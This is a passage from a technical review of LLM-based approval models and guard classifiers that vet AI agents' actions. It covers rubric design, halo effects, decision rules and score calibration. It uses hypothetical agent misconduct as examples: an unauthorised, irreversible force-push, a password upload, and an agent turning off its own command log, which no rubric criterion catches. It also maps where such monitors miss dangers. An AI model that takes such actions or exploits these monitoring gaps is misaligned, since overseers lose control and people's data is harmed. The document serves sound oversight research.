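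The main argument for splitting a risk judgement is that a single score hides how the rater weighed different factors. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific requests, describes a pilot study in which experts gave each answer one harm score and agreed poorly. Some answers gave detailed instructions for something minor, while others were vague about something catastrophic, and the experts weighed these differently. The benchmark therefore scores how usable an answer is separately from how much new risk it adds. Two reviewers of the force-push could likewise agree that it is irreversible and unauthorised but weigh those facts differently, and a rubric would at least show where they disagree.

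### Checklists compared with overall judgements

Two early papers reported better agreement with checklists than without. CheckEval (2024) replaced broad criteria for summaries, such as fluency, with human-written yes/no questions, and scored each summary by its share of "yes" answers. TICK (2024) had a language model write a checklist for each task.

Later work is more mixed. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models' verdicts with human labels, with and without checklists. The models wrote out their reasons first even without a checklist, so checklists were being compared with a reasoned overall judgement. When picking the better of two answers, six of the eight models did worst without a checklist. Using a checklist only where a model's repeated verdicts disagreed significantly improved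 results in 20 of 48 combinations of model and checklist type.

The same approach produced no significant improvement in any of the 48 combinations when the task was to rate a single answer from 1 to 5. An approval model's job is closer to this task, because it judges one action with nothing to compare it to. But the test could have missed a real benefit, because it had only 250 answers and the human raters' scores correlated at just 0.35 on the easier half and 0.52 on the harder half.

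In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether rewording a rubric improves it. They split rubrics into smaller criteria, found the ones on which five judges disagreed most, and had a model rewrite them. On a collection of summaries, the judges then agreed more with each other but no more with human experts. Their agreement with the experts, measured by Kendall's tau (how similarly two raters rank the same items), changed by -0.007, with a plausible range from -0.037 to 0.021. The rewriting did not clearly improve either kind of agreement on dialogues or on HealthBench (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of chatbots' medical answers. Agreement between models therefore doesn't show that they are applying a rubric as its author intended.

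Some of the benefit of a rubric may come from telling the model what to look for, which doesn't require splitting the judgement. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had GPT-5.4 score four answers to each of 1,753 questions and counted how often the best one scored highest. Adding one sentence about what mattered for that type of question raised accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7%. On safety questions, where the sentence told the model to focus on whether the answer refused harmful requests, accuracy rose by 3.3 points.

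Lail and Markham, who work for a company that sells evaluation tools, also tried asking for the same overall score eight times and averaging the results. This raised accuracy to 81.5% at five times the cost. It looks like a better use of extra calls than scoring separate criteria, but much of the gain probably came from breaking ties. The test counted a tie for first place as an error, and averaging cut ties from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%. An approval model that judges one action has no ties for first place, so it would not get that part of the gain.

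### What to split

A rubric can split the thing under review or the standard it has to meet. For the force-push, the model could look for a problem in each of the agent's commands, or it could check whether the agent met each requirement in the company's policy. The first method could easily miss a skipped step, such as making a backup, because no command in the list is wrong.

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, measured this difference. The models judged whether a reference text fully supported, partly supported or didn't support an answer. Correct but incomplete answers counted as partly supported. In one design, the model split the answer into claims and checked each against the reference. In another, it split the reference into claims and checked whether the answer covered each. In a third, it made an overall judgement using a written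 rubric.

On ASQA, a set of questions that each have several right answers, GPT-4.1 was correct 56.5% of the time when it split the answer, 72.0% when it made an overall judgement and 93.3% when it split the reference. Half of the test answers gave only part of the reference, so every claim in them could be true even though the answer was incomplete. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers were common misconceptions, splitting the answer did at least as well as the overall judgement for all four models tested.

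Zhang made the labels by cutting reference answers in half, so splitting the reference matched the labelling method. When Zhang labelled 60 cases by hand, using a looser standard of completeness, splitting the answer did slightly better than the overall judgement for every model. The requested JSON also put the verdict before the list of claims, and the effects might have been larger with the claims first.

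This is a reason to build an approval model's rubric from the policy's requirements when the danger is something the agent failed to do. Checking each command may work just as well for catching harmful actions, such as sending a password to a stranger.

### One call or one call per criterion

The model can answer all four questions in a single JSON object, or the software can ask each one in a separate call. In a single object, earlier answers can influence later ones, just as a rationale can influence the decision after it. For example, once the model has written that the force-push is irreversible, it may be less likely to treat an ambiguous instruction from the user as authorisation. If the software asked about authorisation in a separate call, the model would not see the earlier answer.

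When human raters let a general impression or one striking feature influence ratings that are supposed to be separate, psychologists call it the halo effect. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges of text and images, attributes the same effect in language models to writing one token after another, which makes them more likely to favour the same answer on every criterion when they grade several in one pass. The order of the criteria also affects the scores. Xu and colleagues reordered the criteria within a single prompt and found significant changes in the scores in 58 of 60 tests.

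Halo is hard to measure because some of the correlation between criteria is real. Good essays tend to be both well argued and well written, and actions that destroy data may well be unauthorised more often than other actions. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) removed the correlation that an essay's overall quality would explain, then measured the correlation that remained between the model's scores on five criteria. For six cheap models, the median remaining correlation was 0.31 when they scored all five criteria in one call and 0.16 when they scored each in its own call. This test was exploratory, and it measured halo rather than accuracy.

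When a model grades a whole rubric in one call, its scores may still show no more halo than a human reviewer's. On two sets of English essays, Sunkavalli found median correlations between scores on different criteria of 0.19 and 0.37 for the models. For trained human raters of the same essays, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second.

Less halo should make verdicts more accurate, but a direct comparison of the two methods found little difference. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had three fast, cheap models make 5,003 judgements with human labels, drawn from nine collections that included chemistry answers, medical advice, essays and dialogues. Each model worked through one criterion per call, then through whole rubrics in one call. These are the changes when the models moved from separate calls to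 a single call:

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy, all collections (points) | +1.5 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| Accuracy without the learner essays (points) | -0.5 | -0.7 | +1.2 |
| Cost | -45% | -44% | -19% |

The clearest gains came on a set of essays by English learners. Luna and Gemini had scored these much more harshly than the human raters, and were less harsh when given the whole rubric. On HealthBench, the change was half a point or less for every model. Individual verdicts changed more than the averages. Luna gave a different answer on 24% of the judgements, though repeating an identical whole-rubric request for a sample of them also changed 14% of the answers in that sample.

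Separate calls needed 4.9 times as many requests but cost at most 1.8 times as much, because most of the cost was for text about each criterion, which the models wrote with either method. The extra cost also depends on the order of the prompt, because providers charge less for the opening of a prompt when they have recently processed the same opening. Rao and Callison-Burch put the criterion before the text to be graded, so the discount covered little more than the general instructions. An approval model may have to read a long history of an agent's work, and putting that history before the criterion would let the discount cover it too.

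Asking for written reasons can make separate calls worse. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to choose the better of two answers, or call a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. They scored the choices against human ones on 2,205 pairs using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three possible choices. Without written reasons, separate calls lowered macro-F1 by 0.2 points. When the models had to give a reason before each choice, separate calls lowered it by 3.0 points, and all twelve models did worse.

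The reasons were about 65 words long in separate calls, compared with 33 otherwise. The models also called far fewer ties than people did. A model that has to write about one criterion alone may find a small difference and treat it as decisive. If approval models do the same, a separate call asking the model to explain how the force-push affects secrets could report a problem that doesn't exist. The experiment is weak evidence on safety because the human annotators called a tie on 95% of the safety comparisons and the guidelines excluded refusals.

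Separate calls did better in a task with many more details to check. In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, Goh and Mueller (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to find mistakes in data that other models had extracted from documents. Checking each field in its own call was consistently better at finding errors than checking all fields at once. One of their collections had 56 categories of personal information, and a model may not give each one enough attention in a single call. A rubric with four questions has far fewer items to check, so a developer could reasonably start with one call and split it only if tests show a benefit.

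### Turning the answers into a decision

The strictest rule denies the request if any criterion fails. Suppose the rubric has ten criteria, and the model wrongly fails 2% of harmless requests on each. If the errors are independent, the share of harmless requests that the system blocks is

1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.817 = 18.3%.

The share can range from 2%, if the errors all fall on the same requests, to 20%, if no two errors fall on the same request. The system would therefore block between 20 and 198 of the 990 harmless requests in the earlier table. To keep the total at 2% with independent errors, the model could wrongly fail only about 0.2% of harmless requests on each criterion.

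Goh and Mueller's extraction results for financial documents are close to what independent errors would produce. Each document had seven fields, and GPT-5 got 94.9% of the fields right. If its errors were independent and the fields equally hard, it would get every field right in 0.949⁷ = 69.3% of the documents, and it did so in 70.0%. For the other four models, the same calculation was also within 1.5 points of the measured figure. Errors clustered more across the 56 categories of personal information. There, GPT-5 got 97.9% of the fields right and got every field right in 46% of the documents, where independence predicts 30%. Risk criteria probably overlap more than the fields of a financial document, since one misread command can affect several answers.

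An error rate of 2% may also be optimistic. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a small open-weight judge agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of 664 rubric items. If a model wrongly failed 10.7% of harmless requests on each criterion, four independent criteria would block 36% of them and ten would block 68%. The true false positive rate would be lower, because some disagreements are items the judge wrongly passed. But *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that judges were systematically stricter than experts about whether an answer met a criterion, and under this rule errors of that kind accumulate as criteria are added.

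Independent errors do help when the request is dangerous. Suppose a request should fail three criteria, and the model detects each failure 90% of the time. It misses all three only 0.1% of the time (0.1³) if its errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they coincide. The halo effect makes errors coincide, so under this rule it should reduce false positives and increase false negatives. Judging each criterion in a separate call should do the reverse, even if accuracy on each criterion stays the same.

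An average blocks fewer harmless requests but can let one critical failure pass. A command that uploads a password but meets the other nine of ten criteria scores 0.9, so a system that approves anything above 0.8 would run it. Unequal weights can fix this for only a few criteria. To block a request alone, a criterion needs at least 0.2 of the total weight, so at most five criteria can do this. If five do, the rest have zero weight.

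Another compromise is to block a request only if it fails at least two criteria. With ten independent criteria and the same 2% error rate, this rule would block only 1.6% of harmless requests. It would stop the force-push, which fails three criteria. But if the password upload fails only the criterion about secrets, and the model notices that 90% of the time, the rule would stop the upload only about 15% of the time, because another criterion would also have to fail by mistake.

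For scored criteria, Goh and Mueller use the harmonic mean, which gives low scores much more influence:

H = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ).

Nine scores of 1 and one of 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.91 but a harmonic mean of 10 / (9 + 10) = 0.53. One bad score can therefore bring the result below the threshold, while several slightly imperfect scores lower it only slightly.

A developer can also give some criteria a veto and average the rest. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test for chatbots that support family caregivers, includes conditions that cause failure regardless of the other scores. For an approval model, exposing secrets could be a veto, while running a command that is hard to reverse could just lower the score. Each veto still adds false positives, so a short list of vetoes works better than a long one.

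### Dangers that no criterion covers

Risk often depends on how the criteria interact. Deleting a temporary file is irreversible but harmless. Sending an email affects someone else but is fine if the user asked for it. The force-push is dangerous because it is both irreversible and unauthorised, and it affects a colleague. A rule that denies every irreversible action would block the file deletion, and averaging the criteria would give each failure the same weight in every situation.

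A program can handle some interactions between rubric answers, for instance by denying an action only if it is both irreversible and unauthorised. Four yes/no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, so a developer can choose a decision for each one, but ten questions have 1,024. The content being judged can also be dangerous only when its parts are combined. In one prompt design from *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), the judge splits an answer into claims and labels the answer harmful if any claim gives actionable dangerous information. A dangerous set of instructions could pass that test if each step were harmless by itself.

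A rubric can also miss a danger that nobody listed. Suppose the agent turns off the log that records its own commands. This passes all four criteria if the agent can turn the log back on, the user gave it control of the settings, nobody else uses the computer, and no secrets leak. The grading prompt in *RealGUINoise* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate graphical interfaces, has the same limitation. If the benchmark lists unsafe actions or an unsafe consequence for a task, the judge counts a step as unsafe only if it matches a listed action or leads to that consequence. The judge makes a general assessment only when the benchmark lists neither.

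One remedy is to write a new rubric for each task. In *BARC-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol used such rubrics to judge whether agents had taken harmful actions. It agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 90.0% of 300 attempts, while pairs of reviewers agreed 93.3% of the time. The reviewers saw the model's verdicts, which may have raised the agreement. The benchmark's designers knew what each task was meant to test, whereas an approval model has to judge requests that nobody has seen before.

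A catch-all criterion, such as "Is there any other serious reason to deny this?", covers unforeseen requests in principle. The grading prompt in *CONTRA* (2026), which tests personalised agents, similarly tells the judge to reason from first principles when a case doesn't fit the listed markers. But *CONTRA* doesn't measure what that instruction adds. A catch-all is an overall judgement inside the checklist, so it is likely to be less reliable than the narrow questions around it. If it wrongly failed 5% of harmless requests, adding it to the ten criteria above would raise the share blocked from 18.3% to 22.4%. If the model answers every criterion in a single call, having already found no problem on the earlier ones could also make it less likely to raise a new concern.

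Another reply is to learn from human decisions how much each criterion matters. LLM-Rubric (2024), which predates most current models, does this. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, LLM-Rubric feeds the model's answer probabilities for each question into a small network that learns to predict how individual human raters would judge. Such a network can learn that two failures together are worse than either alone, but it can't learn about a danger that none of the questions mentions.

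Fitting the weights also requires labelled cases, and dangerous ones are rare. Sunkavalli adjusted models' total essay scores using 100 essays that people had scored. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the typical error fell from 191 points to 160 with a simple shift and to 154 with a straight-line adjustment. A more flexible adjustment did worse than either, at 178, because it fitted quirks of the 100 essays. Fitting weights for ten criteria and their interactions would involve estimating far more values, so a company with only a handful of known dangerous requests should probably set the weights by hand.

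A language model can combine the grades instead. In *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025), Llama 3 8B graded search results on four criteria, and a further prompt turned the four grades into one label. This method had the best score in 14 of 36 comparisons, more than any other method, but its labels were more lenient than those of human judges. Leniency hardly matters for search results if the ranking stays the same, but an equally lenient approval model would let more dangerous actions through.

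The last reply is to keep an overall judgement alongside the rubric. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) uses a rubric much like the force-push one, with questions about whether the agent stayed within its authority, whether it did anything unsafe and how severe the effects were. It also asks for an overall safety score on a five-level scale. The scoring instructions say that a user's consent does not make a harmful action safe, which stops a reassuring answer from cancelling out an alarming one.

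The best evidence for combining an overall check with a field-by-field check comes from data extraction. Goh and Mueller found that an overall check systematically missed mistakes in certain fields, which a field-by-field check caught because it required a judgement on each one. Their method combines both checks, and it was the best at detecting documents with errors in all four collections and for all five models whose output they tested. However, it makes five calls with different prompts, so some of the gain may come from averaging over more calls. Goh and Mueller also work for Cleanlab, the company that offers the method.

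An overall judgement can correct a rubric only if it is right where the rubric is wrong, and similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers, and examined its most confident errors on scored criteria. The three language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. Asking the same approval model for both a rubric and an overall verdict could produce even more overlap, so a developer would need labelled requests that the rubric got wrong to find out whether the overall verdict gets any of them right.

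## Are the confidence and risk scores in a structured verdict reliable?

Suppose the developer adds a `risk_score` field to the force-push schema, running from 0 to 100, and the program approves any request that scores below 80. The model writes 85, so the program blocks the force-push. But 85 could be the chance that the command does harm, the severity of the harm, or a mixture of both. A `confidence` field would instead give the estimated chance that the verdict is right, so 95% confidence in an approval implies an estimated 5% chance of danger.

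### Calibration and ranking

If a score stands for a probability, a developer can compare it with what actually happened. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts cases into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of cases that turned out to be dangerous:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |observed share in bin b − average score in bin b|,

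where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and N is the total. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each score pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a dangerous case and 0 for a harmless one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. Suppose a model scores 100 requests. It gives 20 of them a risk of 0.9, and 10 of those are dangerous. It gives the other 80 a risk of 0.1, and 4 of those are dangerous. The ECE is 0.2 × |0.5 − 0.9| + 0.8 × |0.05 − 0.1| = 0.12. The Brier score is (10 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9² + 4 × 0.9² + 76 × 0.1²) / 100 = 0.122.

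Ranking is a separate matter. A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Here are three ways to score the same 100 requests:

| | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original scores (0.9 and 0.1) | 0.12 | 0.122 | 0.80 |
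| Corrected scores (0.5 and 0.05) | 0 | 0.088 | 0.80 |
| A score of 0.14 for every request | 0 | 0.120 | 0.50 |

Correcting the scores fixes their calibration but leaves the requests ranked in the same order. The last row shows a constant score of the kind mentioned earlier, which is perfectly calibrated but useless.

When dangerous requests are rare, a model can also get a low ECE without identifying any of them. If 10 requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a model that gives every request a risk of zero has an ECE of 0.01. Small samples, by contrast, tend to inflate ECE. Nobody can observe the true risk of a single request, only whether it did harm, and *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) warns that this makes estimates of calibration noisy and biases ECE in finite samples. In a bin of 20 requests that each have a true risk of 50%, the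 observed share of harmful requests would typically differ from 50% by about nine percentage points by chance, and ECE would count that difference as the model's error.

### Reading a score from the label

A developer can get a score without adding a field to the schema. When the model writes its decision, the developer can read the probabilities of "approve" and "deny" and divide each by their sum. A mask renormalises probabilities in the same way, so this token probability score also doesn't show how much probability the model put on other words, such as "unsure", unless the developer records the sum too.

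When the rationale comes first, the score also depends on which rationale the model happened to write. In the earlier example, a single run would return 0.9 for denial if the rationale mentioned the colleagues and 0.2 if it didn't, but never the average of 0.69. To estimate that average, the developer would have to generate several rationales and average their scores.

Many commercial services don't return token probabilities. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) compared models on content moderation and got token probabilities from OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini but not from its newer reasoning model, gpt-5.4-mini. For models like gpt-5.4-mini, the developer has only the number that the model writes in a field.

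### Why stated numbers cluster

Models asked for a score from 0 to 100 use very little of the scale. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B to classify film reviews and state its confidence. The model gave only eight different values over the whole collection, and more than half of its scores were exactly 95%. Small models can be even more uniform. Of the seven open-weight models in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), six stated at least 95% confidence on more than 87% of the trials that produced a readable number.

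Larger commercial models also give the same few confidence scores most of the time. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. For every model, three values made up at least 78% of the confidence scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a score of 100 on 68% of questions but was right on only 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and it was right 85% of the time when it did.

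Part of the reason is that the model generates the number as text. If the software always picks the most probable token, a model that gives "95" a probability of 0.4 and spreads the rest over many other numbers will write "95" every time. Dai and Wang suspect that how common a number is in text shapes the answers as much as any assessment of the question does. When they changed the scale to run from 60 to 100, the models' answers still clustered near the top.

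The choice of scale also affects the quality of confidence scores. Dai and Wang measured how well stated confidence separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones, relative to how good the model was at the task, with 1 meaning no information was lost. GPT-5.2 scored 0.92 on the usual 0–100 scale and 0.95 on a 0–20 scale, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0.74 to 0.79. The 0–20 scale beat the 0–100 scale for all the models, and a 0–5 scale was the worst. The gains are small, and none of the tasks involved risk, but a developer who changes the range of a score field should expect the quality of the scores to change too.

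Because the stated confidence scores cluster around a few values, developers have few usable thresholds. In the film-review test, a developer could discard the least confident 23.6% of Qwen3-32B's answers and get 97.9% accuracy on the rest. To reach 98%, the developer would have to discard 39.7%, because no stated score fell between those two cutoffs.

Merdjanovska and colleagues recover some of the lost detail by combining the two sources. They average the possible digits at each position, weighted by their token probabilities. Suppose the model writes "95", having given probabilities of 0.6 to 9, 0.3 to 8 and 0.1 to 5 for the first digit, and 0.8 to 5 and 0.2 to 0 for the second. The score is 10 × (9 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.1) + 5 × 0.8 = 87. On the film reviews, this method produced hundreds of different values, and the developer could reach 98% accuracy by discarding only 28.1% of the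 answers. But average calibration over four datasets hardly changed, with an ECE of 0.234 compared with 0.235. The method also requires token probabilities, so it cannot be used with services that withhold them.

### Which source is better calibrated?

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, compared the two sources by giving 17 models ten facts about each person in a US Census survey and asking whether the person earned more than $50,000. People with the same ten facts can have different incomes, so a good model should often be unsure. Approval decisions are similarly uncertain when the agent's history leaves out something important, such as who else uses the branch.

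GPT-4o mini had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.24 when the score came from the probabilities of the answer letters and 0.05 when the model stated a probability. Its AUC fell slightly, from 0.85 to 0.83. Most of the models trained to follow instructions showed the same pattern, though some improved little (Llama 3 70B's ECE only fell from 0.27 to 0.25). Instruction training seems to be responsible for the poor calibration of scores taken from the answer letters. Base models tended to give scores near 0.5, while their instruction-trained versions gave scores near 0 or 1, even when the facts were weak evidence about income.

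Results from other studies mostly point the same way, with one clear exception. Hu's models answered in a JSON object with a judgement and a confidence from 1 to 10, on seven sets of about 200 texts, half of them harmful. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 14 models pick the better of two answers, one correct and one subtly wrong. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared token and stated confidence on the same questions with varied prompts. The table gives one model's ECE from each:

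| | Model | Token probability | Stated number |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cruz and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Hu | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Merdjanovska and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Tian and colleagues | GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* | Gemma-3-4B | 0.50 | 0.78 |

The task's difficulty probably explains the last row. Gemma-3-4B was right only 15.7% of the time, so its usually high stated confidence was bound to produce a huge error.

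Tian and colleagues' results show how strong this habit is. When a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE and accuracy gives the average confidence. For 13 of the 14 models, this sum is between 82% and 95%, although their accuracy ranged from 20% to 77%. Stated confidence was therefore about the same whether accuracy was high or low. As a result, it will look well calibrated on a test that the model finds easy and badly calibrated on a hard one, and a developer can't assume that calibration measured on routine commands will hold for the difficult requests where a score would be most useful.

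In Hu's experiment, all six general-purpose models had lower calibration error (ECE) with stated confidence, but their token scores were better at identifying which verdicts were wrong. That makes token scores more useful for choosing which cases to send to a person. When Hu removed the least confident half of the cases by token score, Gemma-2-9B's error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, but OLMo-2-7B still got 24.7% of the remaining cases wrong. OLMo had the lowest ECE of the five models in Hu's main ranking, yet it missed 54% of harmful texts, more than any of the others.

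### Guard models and predictions about people

Models built for moderation have had the same problem for some time. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models, which screen a chatbot's incoming and outgoing messages, on 12 public test sets. Even the best had an average ECE of 14.4% on users' prompts and 11.4% on chatbots' responses. Most of the models they examined in detail gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%.

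The calibration error also varied widely. WildGuard's ECE on prompts ranged from 4.4% on one test set to 33.8% on another. On prompts written to get past safety measures, its F1 was high, at 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. Llama Guard's ECE on chatbot responses ranged from 10.5% to 49.4% depending on which model had written them. An approval model's calibration could shift in a similar way when a company upgrades the agent whose commands the model reviews.

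Besides being overconfident, risk scores can be too high or too low across a whole dataset. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) extended the census work to 31 datasets from fields such as medicine, finance and transport. The median ECE was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B. Both models ranked the cases reasonably well (the median AUC was a little over 0.7 for each), so their scores reflected which facts raised the risk. But on many datasets the scores were consistently too high or too low because they didn't match how common the outcome was.

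Ren and colleagues also tried predicting other columns of the same datasets. Only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's AUC was between datasets, and the rest was between questions about the same data. So a company that has shown its model can predict whether a command is reversible shouldn't assume the model can also predict whether the user would object to the command.

Some risk estimates have been well calibrated. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) asked models to estimate how often an AI agent would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, and the two frontier models' estimates had an ECE of 1.6 to 4.1 points. But the models saw descriptions and success rates for all the other agents on the same benchmark, and the researchers averaged the answers of five simulated experts. A model that sees other agents' results has much less need to guess how common success is, which is where Ren and colleagues' models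 failed. An approval model might likewise do better if its prompt said how often similar requests had turned out to be harmful, though the experiment didn't test this.

### Reasoning and strict thresholds

The schema for the force-push puts the rationale first so that the reasons can inform the decision. Apple researchers Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning's Razor* that reasoning first can make the score less useful when false alarms must be rare. They studied safety classification and hallucination detection, which checks whether source documents support an answer. For safety, they trained Llama 3 8B on labelled conversations with written reasoning. They also tested specialised hallucination detectors and ready-made models, some built to reason. Each model classified the same cases with and without reasoning.

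Their method of reading scores closely resembles a structured verdict. For a direct classification, they ended the prompt with the partial JSON string `{"classification": "` and read the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next token. In the other condition, they let the model finish its reasoning before adding the classification key and reading the same two probabilities. In both cases, they normalized the probabilities by dividing by their sum.

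Reasoning generally raised accuracy, by as much as 11.1% among the trained models. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the trained safety classifier caught 76.9% of unsafe texts when it reasoned, but it also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When Chegini and colleagues raised the threshold until the classifier flagged at most 1% of safe texts, it caught only 13.8% of unsafe ones. The version without reasoning caught 40.0% at the same limit.

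Reasoning can help at one threshold and hurt at another because it changes how confident the model is in its mistakes. In the earlier example with 990 harmless requests, a 1% limit allows nine false alarms. Suppose that after reasoning, the model wrongly gives 30 of those requests a score of 0.99. Staying within the limit then requires a threshold above 0.99, which also misses every dangerous request that scored 0.99. Without reasoning, the model might make more mistakes but score them around 0.6, so a threshold of 0.75 would exclude them and still catch most dangerous requests.

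With reasoning, most scores in the experiment were below 0.1 or above 0.9, and scores for wrong verdicts were as extreme as those for correct ones. Without reasoning, many more scores were between 0.3 and 0.7. Chegini and colleagues also cut the reasoning short after each token and read the score. For one harmless message, the probability of "Unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning continued. It also rose on average across all the false alarms, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they had selected cases that ended above 0.5, which guaranteed some rise.

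*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) avoids that problem by following right and wrong answers separately, in models that answer questions about images. Confidence in the final answer rose at nearly the same rate in both groups. Confidence was higher when the final answer had appeared more often in the reasoning, and lower when the reasoning was longer, so length does not explain the rise. If approval models behave the same way, a rationale that ends with "so this should be denied" will push the probability of "deny" close to 1 even when the case for denial is weak, because the label only repeats what the model has just written.

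Stated confidence was no way out. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, for a classification and a confidence from 0 to 100, then compared recall at the 1% limit on the safety tests:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Token probability score | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Reasoning improved the stated scores somewhat, but recall was still zero on four of the nine test sets, compared with five without reasoning. The two kinds of score ranked cases similarly overall, with a correlation above 0.8, but the stated scores again cluster. If more than 1% of harmless texts get the top score, the only way to keep false positives within the 1% limit is to set a threshold that flags nothing.

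Two remedies helped. One was to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least a given percentage certain. Requiring 90% certainty raised the recall of QwQ-32B with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% on ToxicChat, though the models still did better overall without reasoning. The other was to run the model with and without reasoning and average the two token scores. On hallucination detection, the average generally matched or beat the better of the two modes in both accuracy and recall at the 1% limit. On a set of questions about Covid, recall was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% for the average. This set was an exception to the main finding because the reasoning model rarely raised false alarms on it. For an approval system, averaging requires a second run for every request, though the run without reasoning is short.

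### How far the Apple result extends

A year later, the evidence mostly supports the link between reasoning and extreme scores, but it is less clear how much this reduces recall. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a small Llama model on the same dataset of labelled conversations, once with the written reasoning and once with only the labels. The average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without, so reasoning didn't produce the accuracy gain that Apple found. When Na regenerated a reasoning guard's reasoning, the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs, which suggests the verdict was usually fixed before the reasoning began.

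Na also reports that a guard without reasoning kept far more recall than the reasoning guard under a strict limit on false alarms. However, the guard without reasoning was an encoder, which reads the whole text at once and outputs a label without generating text, so the gap could be due to the difference in design or in reasoning.

In one of Hu's comparisons, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs had a token ECE of 0.109, compared with 0.368 for the ordinary version, and its scores were much better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. But the ordinary version flagged 85% of harmless texts, so it had a lot of room to improve. Hu also measured ranking over all cases rather than at a strict limit, and Apple too found that reasoning usually improved ranking overall. The two results are compatible, despite appearing to conflict, if reasoning ranks most cases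 better but leaves a few confident mistakes at the top.

The effect of reasoning on an approval model depends on how the system uses the score. A program that reads only "approve" or "deny" uses the model's default threshold, where reasoning usually helped in Apple's experiments. Reasoning hurts when a developer raises the threshold on a token score to cut false alarms to about 1%, and it hurts less at limits of 3% and 5%.

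### Correcting the scores afterwards

A developer with labelled cases can correct miscalibrated scores without changing the model. The simplest method is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each score by a single number T:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = log(p / (1 − p)) / T.

The developer picks the T that makes the corrected scores fit the labels best. A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. Hu's six models needed values from 2.7 to 9.0. A T of 2.7 turns a score of 0.99 into 0.85, and a T of 9.0 turns it into 0.62. The correction reduced the models' ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

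Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and keeps the cases in the same order, so it changes no verdicts at the default threshold. It can't correct a model that favors one verdict, like the Llama model that flagged nearly everything, or scores that are all too high, like those in Ren and colleagues' datasets. For those, the developer needs to both scale the log-odds and add a constant to them, a method known as Platt scaling.

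Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked best for guards that judge chatbots' responses. For users' prompts, they had more success with contextual calibration, which needs no labelled cases. It measures the model's bias towards a particular label when the input has no real content, then removes that bias from its other scores.

The broadest recent comparison concerns graders. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, applied 17 correction methods to models that rated text from 1 to 5. Of these, 14 brought the ratings significantly closer to human ones. The method that ranked first matches percentiles:

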